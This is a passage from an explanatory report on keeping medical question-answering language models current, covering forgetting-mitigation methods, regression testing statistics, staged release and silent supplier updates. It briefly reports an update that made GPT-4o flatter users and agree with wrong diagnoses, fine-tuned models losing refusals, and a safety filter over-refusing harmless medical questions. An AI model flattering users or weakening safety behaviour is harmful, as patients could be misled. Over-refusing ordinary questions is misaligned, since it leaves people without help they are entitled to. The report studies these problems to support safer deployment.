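Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, using one order and half as many passes through the data. Plain training ended at 41.4% on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 23.2% on T5-base under the same conditions. But GEM, one of the best methods on T5-base, fell from 68.8% there to 38.2% on the smaller Qwen model and reached only 55.6% on the larger one. Separate adapters fell from 68.4% to 59.7%, then improved on the larger model without regaining their earlier lead. Replay and the two penalties benefited more consistently from the larger model. Joint training still led,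 with 77.9% on the 4-billion-weight model. Developers therefore need to test methods on the model they plan to use rather than choose one from the T5-base ranking.

Replay-based methods took roughly four to nine times as much computing as plain training, and GEM took more than six times as much on T5-base. Joint training, which retrains on all the old and new data, took about twice as much on T5-base and six times as much on the larger Qwen model. It may therefore be the better choice for a developer who still has all the old data. The other methods make sense when the old data are gone, too large to reuse or not allowed to leave another hospital.

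### Replaying old examples

In replay, the developer keeps some examples from earlier training and mixes them with the new ones. The model then minimises a combined error:

Total error = error on new examples + λ × error on old examples

The number λ sets how much weight the old examples get. In MedCL-Bench, replay kept only five examples per task, which may explain why it did so much worse than joint training.

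Developers often don't have the old examples, because most suppliers of foundation models don't publish their training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before the update and had it generate substitute examples, starting only from the marker that opens a document. During training, they penalised the updated model whenever its probabilities for the next word in this text differed from the frozen copy's. The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next words, where *p* is the frozen copy's probability and *q* is the updated model's. It is zero when the probabilities match. If the frozen copy gives "bleeding" 80% and "bruising" 20%, and the updated model gives each 50%, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

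The team tried this on Llama-3.2-1B while training it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on borrowed general text, without the comparison to the frozen copy, made the forgetting worse. In a separate experiment with small models, replay also saved time by allowing larger adjustments at each step without the usual forgetting. Smaller adjustments reduce forgetting but require proportionally more steps.

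In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) used a similar idea on a much larger medical project. They gave Llama-3-70B only the marker that opens a user's message, and the model continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way, had three models write three answers to each, and kept the answer those models rated highest. The final training set was 83% this general material and 17% medical questions. The model averaged 39.0 on four general tests before training and 39.2 after. Replacing the general material with each of eight public datasets gave averages between 35.9 and 38.8, so the choice of replay material matters. Ding and Wang did not train a model on the medical data alone, so we can't tell from their experiment how much forgetting the replay prevented.

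Replay protects everything the old model would have written, including outdated medical advice, and none of these experiments tested this drawback. A frozen copy that learned the 2016 aspirin statement may repeat it in the replay text, and the penalty would then push the updated model back towards the old advice. Before training, a developer should remove replay passages related to the recommendations the update is meant to change. Text the model generates for replay can also reproduce private details if the model was trained on patient records.

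### Penalising or blocking harmful changes

Elastic weight consolidation protects old knowledge without storing examples. After the model learns a task, software estimates how much each weight matters to it, by measuring how sharply the model's answers change when that weight moves. During later training, it adds a penalty for moving the important weights:

Total error = error on new examples + (λ/2) × Σ *F* × (*w* − *w*₀)²

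Here *w* is a weight's current value, *w*₀ is its value after the old task, and *F* is its estimated importance. The sum runs over all the weights. If two weights each move by 0.1, the one with importance 10 adds 0.1 to the sum and the one with importance 0.1 adds 0.001. Training therefore tends to change the less important weight to learn the new task.

Elastic weight consolidation needs the old examples once, to estimate how important each weight is. The estimate is made at the old weights, so it becomes less reliable as the weights move away from those values. It may have been poor from the start in MedCL-Bench, where penalizing changes to all weights equally beat elastic weight consolidation in all eight task orders on T5-base.

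Gradient constraints block a harmful change instead of penalising it. The developer stores a few old examples, as in replay. At each step, the software calculates a change that would reduce the error on the new examples and checks whether it would increase the error on the stored ones. If it would, the software replaces it with the nearest change that would not.

Suppose a model has just two weights, and a change of (3, −1) would improve its performance on the new examples, while a change of (0, 1) would improve it on the old ones. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and the negative result means that applying (3, −1) would harm the old task. The software removes the conflicting part and applies (3, 0), which still helps the new task and doesn't affect the old one.

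GEM used the same five stored examples per task as replay and beat it in every task order on T5-base. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the constraints may restrict models like Qwen too tightly, which would explain GEM's poor results on them, but they did not test this. A constraint protects only what the stored examples cover. If none of them mentions a heart-attack survivor, an update can change that advice without the software detecting it.

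### Merging and trimming after training

Merging needs no old examples and almost no computing. The developer takes two models with the same structure and a common ancestor, and mixes each pair of corresponding weights:

Merged weight = (1 − α) × weight in the medical model + α × weight in the general model

Setting α = 0 gives the medical model, and α = 1 gives the general one. A variant called spherical interpolation follows a curve between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, which better preserves their overall size.

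Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, used merging to make their clinical model, GatorTronLlama, able to follow instructions. GatorTronLlama came from continued pretraining on medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes. They merged it at a range of ratios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model trained to follow instructions. The instruction test checks whether a reply meets explicit requirements.

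| Model | Medical tests | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model | 69.0% | 22.4% |
| General model | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Merged, 40% general | 70.4% | Not stated |
| Merged, 70% general | 69.7% | 51.7% |

The 70% merge recovered nearly all of the general model's instruction following and kept a small medical advantage. Producing nine merged models took 40 minutes, while conventional instruction training of the clinical model used 409,593 examples and took more than 18 hours. After later training on 64 examples, the merged model summarised X-ray reports as well as the clinical model did after 256, as measured by overlap with the reference text.

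The study measures forgetting less directly than its title suggests. The clinical model started from the base version of Llama, which had no instruction training, so it had little instruction-following ability to lose. The gains on the medical tests are also small, and the team chose the best ratios using those same tests, which tends to overstate their scores.

Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting in the published models they examined. Like replay, merging may also restore some of the older model's outdated advice with each step back towards that model. A developer who merges after an update should therefore repeat both the general tests and the questions about changed recommendations at each ratio.

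Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, instead undo part of the update. They subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the change in each weight, then cancel the changes that are most likely to do damage. Their score for each change works out as:

Score = size of change × (1 − average weight in that part of the model ÷ size of the original weight)

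The method keeps only the highest-scoring weight changes. If the average weight is 0.1, a change of 0.02 to a weight of 0.5 scores 0.016, but the same change to a weight of 0.05 scores −0.02, so the method restores the old value. In experiments on Llama3-8B, the trimmed models kept nearly all of their new skill and scored about the same as the original model on general tests. The method needs only the weights from before and after the update, but the developer still has to choose how much of the update to keep.

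### Separate adapters

An adapter is a small block of extra weights inserted into a model. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a new adapter for each task. Later training can't make the model worse at an earlier task because it doesn't change that task's adapter. This is why adapters performed nearly as well as joint training on T5-base.

Choosing an adapter for each question is difficult because medical questions often fall under more than one. If a cardiology adapter holds the advice on aspirin and a gastroenterology adapter holds the advice on stomach bleeds, a question about aspirin after an ulcer needs both. An adapter may also be too small for a larger model, which Zeng and colleagues suggest explains the weaker results on Qwen.

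Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also freezes the original weights but often trains one small added set for everything, and those added weights can still change the model's old answers. The evidence on whether LoRA prevents forgetting is mixed. When Huang, Cheng and Wang fine-tuned Llama3-8B on single tasks, LoRA kept its average general score almost unchanged, at 0.61 to 0.62. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. O-LoRA, which is designed to keep successive tasks from interfering, still had a backward transfer of −34 in MedCL-Bench.

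### Training on rewards

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on recorded answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, compared the two methods by training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on seven tasks involving images. Accuracy on the tasks ended an average of 10.4 points below its best level with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3 points below with reinforcement fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 47.5% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after reinforcement fine-tuning.

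The pattern held for US medical licensing questions. A text-only Qwen model learned these questions and school mathematics, one after the other. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 49.6% on the medical questions when it learned them first and 58.2% when it learned them last. With reinforcement learning, the scores were 60.7% and 62.3%.

Lai and colleagues attribute the stability to how the method adjusts the model's weights. It scores each answer as (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation. If the model writes eight answers and all of them are right, or all of them are wrong, no answer is better than the others, so the weights don't change. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights towards the recorded answer every time.

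The same property limits what the method can teach. On questions about pathology images, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. A model that sometimes advises a 64-year-old not to start aspirin can learn to do so consistently. But if a new guideline recommends a drug that the model never mentions, every attempt earns the same low reward and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning seems better suited to getting a model to use advice it already has than to adding new facts.

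The comparison also favoured reinforcement learning because its adjustments were a tenth as large per step as those in ordinary fine-tuning, and smaller adjustments reduce forgetting by themselves. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting from both kinds of training in published models. Part of Lai and colleagues' result may therefore come from this difference in settings.

### Why studies disagree about how severe forgetting is

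Some studies report that general abilities collapse after an update, and others report almost no loss. When Huang, Cheng and Wang fine-tuned all the weights of Llama3-8B on a single task, its average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 0.62 to between 0.12 and 0.17. Harmon and colleagues examined almost 30 combinations of model and training and found low to moderate forgetting in most. Doll and colleagues found no loss of general abilities in their German medical models after merging.

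Model size explains some of this. Larger models forgot less in the studies by Harmon and colleagues and by Marek and colleagues, and the smallest model in MedCL-Bench had the worst results. But Llama3-8B has about 36 times as many weights as T5-base and still collapsed, while some of the German models that kept their abilities had only half a billion weights.

The training method probably matters more. The collapses followed repeated training on narrow tasks with short answers and no safeguard for the old abilities. Doll and colleagues trained on millions of varied documents and then merged, and Ding and Wang made only one pass through a mixture that was mostly general text. Harmon and colleagues studied models that companies had chosen to publish, which may exclude the worst failures.

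Some of the loss may also come from how the questions are asked. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised in coding that answer a question about a US president and then continue with computer code, which makes the answer hard to extract. Such a model still has the fact but no longer replies in the expected form. A tester can check for this by putting a few worked examples before the old questions. If the score recovers, better instructions or a little more training on the format may fix the problem; otherwise, the developer has to restore the knowledge itself.

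None of these studies measures whether training a model on one revised guideline damages its advice based on another, which is the loss a hospital is most likely to care about. Scores on mathematics or general knowledge can stay level while the model forgets a few medical recommendations. Developers should use published results to choose which methods to try, then measure the damage on the hospital's own questions.

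### Lost refusals and warnings

An update can also weaken safety behaviour that knowledge tests don't measure. Suppliers train general models to refuse dangerous requests and to direct people in danger to sources of help. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the training material is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker refusals in Llama-3.1-8B after training on ordinary instructions and on MedQA.

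Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 medical requests that a model should refuse or handle with great caution. A GPT-5 model judged the replies, and a smaller version of that model agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample. The table gives the share of replies with unsafe content for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three medical models from the same Llama family.

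| Model | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| Medical fine-tune published by an individual | 4.8% |
| Aloe-Beta | 23.9% |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% |

The damage depends on how the model is trained. Aloe-Beta's training included examples of safe behaviour, and it was much safer than the base model it started from, which gave unsafe replies 59.7% of the time. It was still far less safe than Llama's instruction-trained version, which a hospital could have used instead. Li and colleagues compared finished models with different training data and settings, so their figures can't isolate the effect of medical training alone.

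*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives a different ranking. Safety improved in UltraMedical and worsened in Aloe, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3, and medical training had no significant benefit overall. The study tested models for controlling robots that assist patients rather than answering written requests. A safety result for one use therefore doesn't carry over to another, and a hospital has to test the updated model in the role it will have.

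Developers can add a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. The filter Llama Guard cut OpenBioLLM's unsafe replies from 61.8% to 0.1%, but it also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless medical questions. Blocked requests get a bare refusal, so adding the filter lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for safe, useful guidance from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. Someone who asks about an overdose because they are at risk would not be directed to emergency care. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead restore refusals by adjusting the fine-tuned model's weights, using the original model as a guide (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*).

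Missing warnings are harder to detect than missing refusals. MedHarm uses dangerous requests, so it would not reveal that an updated model answers an ordinary question about aspirin without mentioning bleeding. Fine-tuning on short answers could plausibly cause this, since the examples give the recommendation without the caution. A regression set can cover both problems by including requests that the old version refused and ordinary questions whose answers must include a particular warning. It can also include harmless questions that a more cautious version might wrongly refuse.

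## Comparing an updated version with the old one and watching it in use

Any method of updating a medical question-answering system can make correct answers wrong. Before a new version replaces the old one, the hospital or developer has to run both on the same cases and examine where the answers differ. Checking continues after release because medical advice changes, suppliers alter the models they host, and the software that marks the answers can change too.

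### Recording what changed

The first step is to list every difference between the two versions in the model and its settings, the standing instructions, the search method, the document library and the safeguards. Zhou recommends running a fixed regression set whenever the model or its supplier, the instructions, the search ranking or a large part of the library changes. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for AI dietary advice, accepts partial re-testing only if the change is isolated and cannot affect clinical decisions. Partial re-testing would be enough for a new colour scheme but not for a reworded instruction.

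An unchanged part of a system can work differently when another part changes. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) describes an assistant whose instructions worked with GPT-4o but did not work as expected with GPT-5, or needed further adjustment. If a hospital changes the model, instructions and library together and the answers get worse, it cannot tell which change was responsible. Testing the new model with the old library first, then adding the new library, separates the causes. Handling the changes separately also lets the hospital make an urgent guideline update without waiting for a model upgrade to pass its tests.

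A hospital that uses a hosted commercial model may never learn exactly what an update changed. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises researchers who use such models to record the supplier's version label, the dates of use and any changes the supplier announced, and to keep the questions and answers. A hospital should do the same, because it can then compare saved answers with new ones even after the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

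### Three sets of questions

The regression set covers the system's most important uses, every serious error found so far, and the refusals and warnings that an update might weaken. It also needs questions close to the changed advice whose answers should stay the same. Huang and colleagues give an example from liver cancer screening, where a guideline revision changed the definition of a high-risk patient but not the next step for a patient with a clear ultrasound and a normal blood marker. A model that changes its answer about that next step has learned the revision too broadly, just as one trained on the 2022 aspirin statement might wrongly advise heart-attack survivors to stop taking aspirin.

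The second set tests whether the system's knowledge is current, using recommendations that have recently changed. The third consists of fresh cases that nobody used to develop the new version. Fresh cases are needed because developers see the regression results and adjust the system until it passes, so a good score on the regression set gradually stops predicting how the system will do on other questions. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that the same thing happens to a sealed set once its results start to guide revisions. If the new version fails on the fresh cases and the developer repairs it, those cases should move to the regression set, and the repaired version should be tested on new ones.

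Someone also has to check the answer keys before each comparison. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) wrote 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and when children need vaccines. Each question stores the address of its source and the sentence that supports the answer, and a program fetches the source again to confirm that the sentence is still there. Even so, the answer to a question on acute rheumatic fever was out of date until Epstein corrected it in October 2026. Epstein could then re-mark the stored replies without questioning the models again, which is a good reason to save full answers as well as marks.

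### Pairing the answers

Suppose a hospital runs both versions on the same 1,000 cases. An answer counts as right only if it meets everything in the case's answer key, so some of the answers marked wrong are harmless. The old version gets 920 cases right and the new one gets 935.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 35 | 80 |
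| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 45 cases and broke 30. The other 925 came out the same, so they say nothing about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the 75 that changed. If the update made no real difference, each of those cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(45 − 30)² ÷ (45 + 30) = 225 ÷ 75 = 3.0

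Chance alone would produce a value this large about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08), so the evidence for an overall improvement is suggestive but not strong. Treating 92.0% and 93.5% as results from two separate sets of cases would discard information and give a p-value of about 0.2.

The picture changes when the hospital separates out the 100 cases about drug doses, where a wrong answer could cause an overdose.

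| Cases | Old version right | New version right | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity dosing (100) | 95 | 85 | 2 | 12 |
| All others (900) | 825 | 850 | 43 | 18 |

Only 14 dosing answers changed, which is too few for the formula above, but the probability can be calculated exactly. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the changes would be like 14 coin tosses. The probability of two or fewer fixes would be (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴, or 0.0065. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 0.013. The new version is better on average but probably worse on dosing, where mistakes are most dangerous, so the hospital should not release it.

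An updated model normally improves on some questions and gets worse on others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two open models 2,000 examination questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, but among the questions where scores had room to change, it did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics, and the newer Qwen model did worse than the older one in law despite a higher total score.

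Cacioli also found that asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and flagged 25% of those that had not. A hospital should therefore ask each version every question several times. It can also compare two runs of the old version. If they already disagree on 40 cases in 1,000, much of the difference between the old and new versions is random variation.

Developers might release the new version anyway and have software send risky questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this with small open models. Among multiple-choice questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident on a question it got wrong than on one it got right 82% to 85% of the time. In use, however, nobody knows which questions the old model would have answered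 correctly. Across all the questions, low confidence identified the broken answer in such a pair only 59% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three updates they describe in detail clearly gained from this, by 1.8 points. Gains were limited because the old model got some of these questions wrong that the new model had answered correctly. In the invented example, a rule that sends every dosing question to the old version would be easier to check, as long as the system can reliably recognise such questions.

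### Deciding how much worse is acceptable

A high p-value doesn't show that two versions are equally good, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. A non-inferiority test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. Before testing, the hospital sets a margin, which is the largest loss it would tolerate. The new version passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than that. The calculation needs the difference between the versions and its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one sample of cases to another:

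Difference = (fixed − broken) ÷ cases

Standard error = √[fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² ÷ cases] ÷ cases

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference. Over all 1,000 cases it extends from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.2, so the new version passes if a loss of up to one point is allowed. On the dosing cases it extends from a loss of 17 points to a loss of 3, so the new version fails.

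A version can also fail because the test is too small. If the update had fixed two dosing cases and broken two, the difference would be zero, but the interval would still reach a loss of 3.9 points. At that rate of change, the hospital would need about 1,500 dosing cases to bring the interval within one point of zero. It may accept a wider margin, but it has to choose the margin before seeing the results.

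Small losses within the allowed margin can also add up. Five updates in a row could each lose almost a point and still pass, leaving the system nearly five points worse than the version the hospital first approved. Each new version therefore needs to be compared with that first version as well as with the one it would replace.

Some errors should have no margin. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging language-model systems in use, separates harms that people can reasonably put a price on, such as wasted staff time, from severe ones, such as a dangerous clinical error. It sets a limit for each severe harm and rejects a system that exceeds any of them, however well the system does otherwise. It applies the limits separately to each affected group of people.

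Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If a hospital tests 20 independent groups and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" result at the 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Holm's correction limits this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and holding the smallest to the strictest threshold. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Epstein used it when comparing every pair among 28 models, and 154 of the 378 tests still showed a significant difference.

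In the invented example, the dosing result of 0.013 would not be significant after this correction if dosing were one of 20 groups, because the limit would be 0.0025. If the hospital had named only three high-severity groups in advance, including dosing, the limit would be 0.0167 and the result would be significant, so it is worth naming a few groups beforehand. For the remaining groups, an uncorrected result is still a good reason for clinicians to read the answers, since checking a false alarm takes a few hours and missing a real problem could injure a patient. Suppliers can also exploit multiple testing by testing 20 groups and advertising the one that improved.

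### Counting changed outcomes

A cheaper warning signal needs no marking at all. Abbas and colleagues sort what a system does with each request into types, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. They then calculate the fraction of requests for which the type differs between versions:

Changed outcomes = requests with a different outcome type ÷ all requests

A high fraction shows the hospital that the system now behaves differently and which requests to look at, but it doesn't mean that the new version is worse. Epstein's results in the table show why this matters. They give the share of questions that each model, without any source text, answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined.

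| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.1% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.2% | 30.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 69.3% | 29.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 57.4% | 36.8% | 5.9% |

The newer Kimi model got 16 percentage points more questions right, but its share of wrong answers fell by only three points, because it stopped declining most of the questions the old one had declined. A hospital that had relied on a doctor looking up whatever the system declined would have lost much of that protection. The newer DeepSeek model gained six points in accuracy and gave wrong answers as often as before. Qwen's newer model scored lower than the old one. With about 136 questions per model, the DeepSeek and Qwen differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the Kimi gain is too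 large for chance to explain.

The signal doesn't detect changes within an answer. If the old version recommended 5 mg of a drug and the new one recommends 50 mg, both count as answering and the fraction stays at zero. It could miss all 12 broken dosing cases in the example. It also gives harmless and dangerous changes the same weight, and it covers only the requests in the test set. The share of previously correct answers that the update broke is more informative, but calculating it requires marking the answers. In the example, this share is 30 of 920 (3.3%) overall but 12 of 95 (12.6%) for dosing.

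### Clinicians read the changed answers

Clinicians should start with the answers the update broke, in order of severity, so the 12 dosing cases come first. For each answer, they rate the harm a patient could suffer by following it. Some will be trivial, such as a missing reminder about follow-up, and a few may each be serious enough to block the release. Next they read the 45 apparent fixes, because an automated grader may have credited a fluent answer that is still wrong. At five minutes a case, reading all 75 takes about six hours.

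Clinicians should also review the cases that both versions got wrong. The old answer may have failed for omitting a minor warning and the new one for giving a lethal dose, but the comparison would show no change. They should also sample the 890 cases that both versions got right, to check the grader.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that the reviewers have no part in choosing the new version and see neither the version labels nor the grader's marks. They cite a study of breast X-rays in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A reviewer who sees that the grader passed an answer could be misled in the same way. Zhou adds that the organisation needs rules linking test results to actions, such as blocking the release or asking for further review, because otherwise good tests may change nothing.

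### Silent running, staged release and a way back

A version that passes can then run silently, receiving the same live questions as the old version while the hospital stores its answers without showing them to anyone. This reveals problems that test cases rarely contain, such as half-finished questions, pasted laboratory reports and slow responses at busy times. If the service gets 20 dosing questions a day, a two-week silent run covers 280. By the 3/*n* rule, even finding no severe errors in those answers would show only that the severe-error rate is below about 1.1%.

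Silent running also can't test conversations properly. A doctor's second question responds to the old version's first answer, so the new version has to continue a conversation it would have handled differently. Silent running doesn't show what doctors would do with the new answers, either.

The next stage is a limited release, for example to one department whose doctors know that the version is new and can easily report problems. Zhou suggests setting stopping criteria beforehand and tracking error rates, time taken and near misses. The hospital should end each stage after a set number of high-severity questions rather than a set number of weeks, because a quiet department could go a month without a high-severity question. For changes that reach many patients or are hard to reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues would ask for more evidence, including a study in the clinic before full release.

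The hospital needs to be able to restore the old version quickly, which means keeping the old model, instructions, settings and search index, and rehearsing the switch. It should be able to restore these without restoring the old library, because if the 2022 aspirin statement arrived in the same release as a faulty model, undoing everything would bring back the 2016 advice. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, recommends that every update have a named approver, a record of what happened and a plan for reversing it.

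A hospital that uses a hosted model may not be able to return to the old version. During the study reported in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. The hospital therefore needs another fallback, even if only a link to the guideline itself.

### When the supplier changes the model

All these steps depend on the hospital knowing when an update is coming. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) consider suppliers that change a hosted model without notice. They cite Anthropic's account of faults in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 although nothing visible to customers had changed.

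Their proposal, published in April 2026, has three parts. First, the customer writes testable requirements for the model's behavior. The second part is a set of tests grouped by type of risk, with a separate result for each group so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. The third is a release gate that blocks the update if any group misses its threshold. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format every structured output correctly and have no security violations.

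Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 programming requests, running each request three to five times. Results for login code and database queries were stable across models, but structured output was not. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed list-processing tasks, Opus 4.5 added extra material around its output, and Sonnet 4 once wrote in the wrong programming language. The clearest sign of an unannounced change was a database function written by Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, while Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days.

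That sign is weak because answers to identical requests also varied within the study, so one failure on the second day could be random. The team worked by hand through the public website, which doesn't show exact version labels, and chose its thresholds by intuition. The study, which included no medical questions, is better evidence for testing each risk separately than for how often suppliers change models without announcing it.

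Three medical studies asked hosted products the same questions on two dates. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) gave 191 practice questions from the UK medical licensing examination to the product labelled "GPT-4" on the ChatGPT website, in June 2023 and again in December 2024. When the questions included answer options, the number it got right rose from 168 to 179. The published p-value of 0.027 is consistent with 16 answers changing from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, so the product probably lost some correct answers while its name stayed the same.

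Without options, the number of correct answers rose from 130 to 156. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for this rise, which must be a mistake, since McNemar's test gives 1.00 only when about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The model first got 61 questions wrong, so it could have corrected at most 61 and, with a net gain of 26, newly missed at most 35. Even that split gives a p-value of about 0.01. Baskaran and colleagues can't say why the scores improved. The questions were public throughout, so later versions may have been trained on them.

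The other two studies found less improvement and more changes in both directions. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, gave chatbots 12 cases about thyroid lumps and thyroid cancer in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed its choice in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Choices matching the guidelines rose from eight to ten for both ChatGPT and Copilot, and from five to six for Gemini, whose underlying model had moved from version 1.0 to 2.5. Some changes moved away from the guidelines. The study compared only one set of answers per date, so random variation may account for part of the change.

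*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* had three models read the same X-rays twice, a month apart.

| Model | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 19 |

McNemar's test found no significant change in any of the models. The test detects only an imbalance between readings that became correct and readings that became wrong, so it found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though 32 of its readings changed. A hospital that relied on the p-value alone would conclude that the model was stable. The study cannot distinguish silent updates from random variation, but either would be a problem for a doctor who asked the same question twice.

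Developers can partly protect themselves from harmful updates by using a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) notes that "GPT-4" covered several dated versions and that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between those of March and June 2023. A developer who had kept using the March version could have avoided that drop for as long as OpenAI offered it. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with whatever they suggested, which is dangerous if a patient proposes the wrong diagnosis. The fault affected the chat product but not the version offered to developers.

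The hospital can also send the model a small set of fixed questions every day, using the settings that make answers vary least, and compare the replies with saved ones. The *LLM Judges as Raters* team detected the loss of Sonnet 4 within hours using questions like these. *Artificial intelligence in orthopaedics should be built with surgeons* argues that purchase contracts should settle who may update the model and when the hospital can suspend it or return to the earlier version. A contract could also require notice of each change and a period in which both versions remain available.

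Hospitals shouldn't assume that a newer version will be better for their purpose. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later releases generally scored higher, but models from the same period differed so much that the release date was a poor guide to performance.

### Watching the system in use

The person responsible for the document library should follow the medicines regulator's safety warnings and drug withdrawal notices, as well as new guidelines and retraction notices. For each notice, that person decides whether any of the system's answers should change, updates the library, adds a test question, and records when the notice appeared and when the live system first gave the new advice. The gap between these dates shows whether the supplier met its 14-day deadline.

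If the hospital has kept the system's answers, it can also find the doctors who received the old advice in recent weeks and tell them. A program like Epstein's reports when a sentence disappears from a source, but it would miss a replacement guideline at a new address if the old page stayed online.

Clinicians review two samples of live answers. A random sample estimates how often the system makes errors in ordinary use. A high-risk sample concentrates on topics where errors do most harm, such as blood thinners, pregnancy and children's doses. The hospital has to analyse the two samples separately. If reviewers find one severe error in 200 random answers and five in 100 high-risk ones, the estimated rate of severe errors in ordinary use is 0.5%, but pooling the samples would give a misleading 2%.

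For ongoing reviews, Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest a cumulative-sum chart, which surgeons have used to track their results. They would use it to track how often clinicians disagree with the automated grader, but it also works for errors. Suppose the system normally makes an error in 2% of reviewed answers. Each error adds 0.97 to a running total and each sound answer subtracts 0.03, but the total never falls below zero. At a 2% error rate, the total tends to fall back. If the rate rises to 6%, the total climbs by about 0.03 per answer on average and passes 3 after roughly 100 answers. The hospital can choose what total triggers an alarm by simulating how often false alarms would occur at the normal error rate.

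*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends distinguishing the supplier's changes from local ones, such as new laboratory equipment, a different form or a different mix of patients. Pinning the model version does not prevent problems caused by a laboratory starting to report results in different units.

### Telling a change in the system from a change in its grader

The automated grader that marks most of the answers is also a language model, so its supplier can change it too. If the share of answers marked safe falls from 97% to 93%, either the system has got worse or the grader has become stricter.

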